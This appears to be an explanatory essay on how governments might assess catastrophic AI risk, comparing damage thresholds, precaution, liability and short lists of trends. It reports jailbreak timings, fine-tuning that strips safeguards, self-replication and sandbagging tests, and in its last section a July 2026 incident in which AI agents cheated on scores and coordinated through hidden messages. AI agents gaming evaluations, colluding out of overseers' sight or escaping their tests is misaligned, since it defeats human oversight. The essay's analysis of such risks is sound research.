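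Experts may give more useful answers to a narrower question. A research paper from Harvard's Belfer Center is a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and works out how. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He says that further training can remove an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

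Casper gives no probability for an attack, though he thinks there may be credible risks within months or a year or two, if there aren't already. His answer still helps a government decide which models to examine first, since that depends on how an attack would happen. To decide how much to spend on examining them, the government would need to know how likely an attack is.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

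Lawmakers can avoid ranking every danger by setting a level of harm above which special duties apply. Casper and his co-authors define a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, because some frontier AI laws use the same figures. California's, one of those laws, requires the harm to come from a single incident.

That condition excludes the 10,000 frauds because no single one comes near the threshold, although together they cost $1 billion. It would still exclude them if their number rose to 100,000 and their annual cost to $10 billion. It would exclude a gradual loss of jobs for the same reason. Other laws cover fraud and employment, so these exclusions don't mean that the legislature thought the harms trivial. But a developer that looks only for risks that meet the law's definition of catastrophic will miss harms that are large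 because they are common.

With a fixed damage threshold, lawmakers do not have to estimate exactly how bad a disaster would be, because a $2 billion event and a $500 billion event both exceed it. The threshold helps much less with judging probability. California's law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and a developer that accepts the billion-dollar figure can still argue that its own model has no material chance of causing such damage. The law also leaves the method of assessment largely undefined, as Jackson and colleagues note, so the regulator has no agreed calculation for answering that argument.

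Prohibition removes the need for a calculation. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. Campaigners for AI "red lines" want similar limits on abilities such as unauthorised self-replication and helping to make weapons. A ban is easiest to write when the forbidden thing has few good uses, as with landmines. It is harder to write for a model that finds flaws in a bank's software, because the model can help the bank as well as a thief.

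### Acting before there is proof

The best-known rule for acting on thin evidence is the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reasons similarly in its September brief on AI agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that agents will stay controllable. The panel makes no recommendations, but offers practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for governments to consider. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further and put the burden of proof on developers. They want developers to approach work that could lead to superintelligence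 cautiously until they have established adequate safety and controllability.

Critics object that precaution can also cause harm. Radiologists already use AI to detect breast cancer earlier, and a rule that delayed such tools by two years would harm patients whose cancer was found too late as a result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. The principle also seems able to justify any rule, since a large enough imagined loss will outweigh the harm the rule does.

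Defenders can reply that the Rio version asks only for cost-effective measures, and that this condition matters even when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a testing rule would halve the chance of the $500 billion disaster. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having when the annual chance is above 0.4%, which is true on only one of the official's two estimates. If it costs $100 million a year, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and the rule is worth having on either estimate. An equally effective pause in development that cost $50 billion a year would be worth having only if the annual chance were above 20%. Anyone proposing the pause would have to argue that the chance is that high, and could not rely on the size of the disaster alone.

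This reply is good but incomplete, because the claim that a rule would halve the chance is itself a guess, and no dollar figure is adequate if the disaster might kill everyone. In that case, defenders rely more on reversibility, since a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't undo an extinction. This argument is strong for most rules, although repeal can't help a patient who died while waiting.

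Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the brief on other grounds, arguing that the panel emphasises abstract risks of lost control over corporate liability and so treats companies' misconduct as a technical mystery. This criticism is only partly fair, since the panel's default interpretation is that basic cybersecurity was at fault. But liability has an advantage when evidence is thin. If a developer must pay for the damage its agents do, the government does not need to forecast that damage, and the developer, which knows the system best, has a reason to do so.

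Liability works well for intrusions and frauds, where the company can pay for the damage and a court can trace it. It works much less well for a $500 billion disaster, because a company with $50 billion in assets can pay for only a tenth of the damage. Even a well-run liability system would leave that company with too little reason to prevent the rest. The case for precaution is strongest for harms of that size.

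## Whether a few trends capture the main dangers

Officials who can't agree on how to rank dozens of dangers might do better to watch the few trends behind them. Heads of AI companies and research bodies have published short lists that could serve this purpose, but most of them mix trends with outcomes and warnings. Officials can measure a trend every few months, such as the growing length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete. An outcome, such as the spread of fake intimate images, has already affected people. A warning concerns something that may happen, such as a loss of control over AI, and officials can't measure it until it does.

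### The short lists in use

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Altman identified two major risks, loss of human control and concentration of power. On the second, Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else".

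Amodei gave the Council a different pair of warnings, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He warned of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and of capabilities outgrowing developers' ability to control them. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarised the executives' warnings as people losing control of AI and AI getting into the wrong hands. Only loss of control appears in all three pairs from that meeting. At an earlier Council meeting, in 2025, a speaker named loss of control, malicious use and a disproportionate concentration of power, according to the United Nations record. These three dangers cover all three pairs.

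*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) describes five risks to civilisation. Three are security threats: AI systems with unpredictable or misaligned goals, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and large actors that use it to impose totalitarian rule. These are also warnings, though they rest on the trend of rapid progress towards what Amodei calls "powerful AI".

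The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mostly describes trends. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The institute deliberately concentrates on effects closely tied to capability and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones, so its trends provide little information about jobs.

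Smith lists twelve takeaways from AI100's panel. Five are mainly trends, five are outcomes and two are warnings, although some belong in more than one group. For example, the takeaway on investment combines a trend in spending with an outcome, the strain on energy and freshwater supplies.

| List | Trends | Outcomes | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman at the Security Council | AI systems are becoming more capable and autonomous | None | Loss of control; concentration of power |
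| Amodei's essay | Progress towards "powerful AI" is accelerating | None | Misaligned systems; attacks by small groups; totalitarian rule |
| AI Security Institute | Models complete longer tasks and give better laboratory advice; open models are catching up | A third of people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | Catastrophic loss of control |
| AI100 | Scaling, investment, concentrated development, governance framed as national security, and the pace of progress | Changes in creative work, science, warfare, trust in recordings and daily life | Harm through cyberattacks; risks that once seemed like science fiction |

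A warning is a little easier to check if it includes a date. Rai reports that in September Amodei expected a more capable group of misaligned agents to be able to take over large parts of the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. But he said only that they could do it, so the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong. By contrast, if the institute says that task lengths are doubling every eight months, anyone can repeat the tests and see whether they still are.

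### Four tests for a short list

A list of trends can replace a longer list of dangers only if it passes four tests:

1. **Coverage:** every main risk has a link to at least one trend.
2. **Separation:** different risks have different patterns of links, so that the list can help an official choose between remedies.
3. **Measurement:** someone can measure each trend repeatedly and in the same way.
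4. **Prediction:** a movement in the trend helps to forecast the harm.

Altman's two risks fail the first test. When a gang clones a grandson's voice to steal from a pensioner, AI has not escaped human control or concentrated power. His list also leaves out much of what specialists worry about. Rai reports that in the study that asked 272 experts about 24 risks, the five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure among developers, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false or misleading information. Altman was giving a speech, though, and may not have meant his two risks to cover everything.

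A fairer list has five trends that recur in these documents: rising capability, more autonomous agents, cheaper access, concentrated development, and safeguards that lag behind. The table below compares them with the eight risks in the 2026 Safety Report. The entries are this reference's own judgements, meant as an illustration. "Yes" means that the trend would clearly worsen the harm if it continued while the other four did not change.

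| Risk | Rising capability | More autonomous agents | Cheaper access | Concentrated development | Lagging safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Influence and manipulation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Reliability challenges | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
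| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Risks to human autonomy | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |

Every row has at least two entries, so the five trends pass the coverage test for these eight risks. The test was fairly easy to pass because the Safety Report had already narrowed its scope. None of the five columns measures the strain on water supplies or the unfair treatment of a farmer who applies for a loan, and competitive pressure, which the experts rated highly, has no column either. The average framework in the MIT repository covers only a third of the repository's subdomains, so five trends that fit one framework may still miss many risks.

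The capability column has a "yes" in seven of the eight rows. The exception is reliability, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes on a given task (though people may then trust it with harder ones). An official who learns only that capability has risen therefore has reason to worry about almost everything, but can't tell from that where to start.

Eight risks make 28 pairs, and a column separates two risks if only one of them has a "yes" in it. A column with k "yes" entries therefore separates k × (8 − k) pairs. Capability separates 7 × 1 = 7 pairs, the fewest of any column. Agents and safeguards separate 15 each, and access and concentration separate 12 each. Together the five columns separate 27 of the 28 pairs. Without the capability column, the other four still separate the same 27.

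Cyberattacks and biological risks are the only pair the trends can't separate, yet they need very different defences. A hospital can install a software patch in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. An assessor might remove the "yes" for agents from the biological row, arguing that a person still has to do the laboratory work. But that row would then match the one for AI-generated content and crime, so the list would no longer distinguish engineered pathogens from forged photographs.

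Other entries are just as debatable. Infobae reports that, according to research cited by the AI100 panel, AI toys and chatbots that act as children's friends often lack the necessary protections. That would justify a "yes" for lagging safeguards in the row on human autonomy, making it identical to the row on AI-generated content and crime. The separation test's count therefore depends on how each entry is judged.

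### One number for ability

Capability is still the easiest of the five trends to summarise. Epoch AI's index gives each model a single score based on roughly 40 benchmarks. Such an index is informative to the extent that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

Suppose the correlation between every two of the 40 benchmarks is 0.6 (an invented figure), where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together. If each benchmark counts equally, the best single dimension explains (1 + 39 × 0.6)/40, or 61%, of the variation in scores. With a correlation of 0.8, it explains about 81%. One number could then replace most of the 40 scores, although it might hide an unusual strength or weakness.

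The AI Security Institute's results are consistent with a large common factor, since models improved in every area it tested. But a single score would hide differences between related tasks. The best systems in 2025 scored up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions, yet models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Models were also better at the early steps of copying themselves to other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at remaining on those computers.

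A few measures of a model's ability may not be enough to predict harm, because harm also depends on attackers, their access and the defences they face. The institute tested whether one such defence, a model's own safeguards, is stronger in more capable models, using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems to make them break their rules. A model's score on a standard capability benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money a company puts into them. Two models with the same score on Epoch's index could therefore differ in whether they help a fraudster.

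### Trends that are hard to measure

Some other trends are harder to track. To study autonomous agents in finance, the institute classified over 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let AI systems take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. This shift is a useful early sign, but the data cover only public listings, so they would not include a private interface that a bank built for its payment agent.

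A common measure of access is how far open models trail closed ones. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute put the gap at four months on one general index and at up to eight months on METR's time horizon. It has since found that leading open models perform about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in hacking has clearly narrowed, but the measures give officials different estimates of how long they have before anyone can download a given ability. Measures of concentration have a similar weakness, because they depend on who counts as one owner.

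"Lagging safeguards" is the hardest of the five to measure. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, Altman told the Security Council that safety techniques must advance at least as fast as capabilities. Checking this requires comparing two rates of progress measured in different units. The institute measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model completes, and safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests.

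Whether safeguards lag behind AI capabilities depends on the model and the danger, and a single trend line would hide those differences. For biological misuse, the institute's experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using a method that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them over 7 hours and required a new method. If that fortyfold increase were a steady trend, the required effort would double about every five weeks, much faster than the length of hacking tasks AI can complete, which doubles every eight months. But these figures cover only two systems and one of the best-defended kinds of request. The institute found much more limited progress for other requests and for open-weight models, and it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

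### When a trend moves and the harm doesn't

Persuasion is a good case for the prediction test. The institute found that larger models are better at changing people's political attitudes in conversation, and that training a model specifically to persuade has an even greater effect. The same methods tend to make models less accurate. In a survey of nearly 2,500 people, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before Britain's 2024 general election.

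In ordinary use, the rise in AI's persuasive ability has so far been a poor predictor of false beliefs among voters. When the institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves, both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, to an almost identical degree. The institute notes that other studies found otherwise, and its own experiment does not cover a chatbot that a political party has trained to persuade.

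Harms that share a cause can also grow at very different speeds. According to Infobae, the AI100 panel reports that fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025, doubling about every six months. Losses from internet fraud and crime in the United States came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and the panel attributes much of the increase to AI. At that rate, losses would double every three years. The fraud figure includes crimes that involve no AI, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, an analyst who knew only how fast models were improving could not have predicted either rate or which would be higher.

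There is a similar gap in biology between written plans and laboratory work. People without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without it. An official could use the trend in written plans to decide when to pay for another trial, but not to forecast attacks.

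### The case for watching a few trends

The best reason to use a short list anyway is that a single trend can determine how much time there is to prepare several defences. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Suppose testers find in January that a closed model can break into a common type of hospital software. If open models trail by four to seven months, hospitals have until between May and August to install a patch before anyone can download a model with the same ability. With the earlier gap of six to ten months, they would have had until at least July.

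A bank with old software faces the same deadline, and a company that sells custom DNA needs to watch the same kind of gap in biology. One measure of access can therefore help three industries that have little contact with each other. The measure is useful only while the closed model's safeguards hold, which is another reason to track access and safeguards together.

A short list also gets attention. A minister can remember five trends but won't read 1,700 database entries. Rai reports that in August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of organisations in an open letter warning that there may be only months to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. So many competitors would probably not have signed a letter about 24 subdomains. Because its subject was narrow, the letter could also name practical steps, such as replacing outdated software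 and sharing information about threats.

Regular monitoring also takes fewer resources when there are fewer measures to track. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the government will use the trends report to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers, and the institute plans regular new editions. If the institute repeats the same tests each time, officials will be able to compare this year with last year, whereas AI100's verdicts allow a comparison only every five years.

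### Where a few trends mislead

A smooth trend can produce a sudden harm when an attack has many steps. The institute tested models on part of a simulated attack with nine stages. Suppose a model has to get through all nine and has the same chance of success at each one.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all nine |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

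The rise from 50% to 70% looks the same on a chart as the rise from 70% to 90%, but it adds only about 4 percentage points to the chance of a complete attack, compared with about 35 for the later rise. An official who waited for visible damage before acting would therefore see very little for most of the climb. She could plot complete attacks instead, but those results would stay near zero for a long time and give her no warning, so she needs both the trend and a model of the attack.

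Trends also interact. If open models caught up completely with closed ones, development would be less concentrated, but the adaptation buffer would disappear. The improvement in one trend would not cancel out the worsening of the other, because a bank's savings on software do not help a hospital under attack. For loss of control, the danger depends on a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it all being present in one system, so tracking the three separately would not show how likely they are to occur together.

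Local institutions matter as well, and none of the five trends describes them. The same app that makes sexualised images is available to pupils in two countries. In one, schools know whom to call and websites remove an image within hours, while in the other the victim's parents spend weeks writing to a company that doesn't answer. The trends in capability and access are the same in both. (The contrast between American and Danish employment may be another example, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.)

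The last weakness is that some dangers have no trend yet. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. When a companion service broke down, posts to an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described anxiety, lost sleep or other signs of withdrawal. This looks like a real problem for some people, but one survey can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. A monitoring team that tracked only established trends would have to leave out emotional dependence until somebody repeated the survey.

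Assessors may also fail to foresee the technology that a danger depends on. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford* describes a 2021 report's forecast that common-sense reasoning would remain difficult for AI, which models such as ChatGPT soon proved wrong. Anyone using that report to draw up a short list of dangers would have had little reason to include people confiding in chatbots.

### Agents that found one another

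The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a fair test of both arguments, because the AI Security Institute had published its trends only seven months earlier. For loss of control, the institute had concentrated on two abilities: self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Success on its simplified self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in about two years. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, and found none.

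Neither measure would have revealed what made the July attack unusual. The agents cheated to get a higher score, which is the opposite of sandbagging, and they formed a group by leaving messages for one another, without needing to copy themselves.

The broader trends were a better guide. The institute had reported that hacking tasks were getting longer, that agents were becoming more autonomous and that capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. Together, these findings gave good reason to expect that an agent would eventually break into something it shouldn't, and to ask developers how they isolated their tests. Asking this would have been useful in July, since poor isolation was part of the problem, but it would not have led anyone to look for a message board.

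A longer list of risks might have led an assessor to consider how agents behave in groups. Anyone who worked through every subdomain of the MIT repository would have come to the dangers of interaction between AI systems, and could have asked what happens when a thousand agents get stuck on the same exercise. But few of the repository's source frameworks include the subject, so an official who relied on only one of those frameworks would probably have missed it too. The trends gave a reason to test groups of agents in 2025, when it was still cheap, but somebody first had to think of testing agents as a group.
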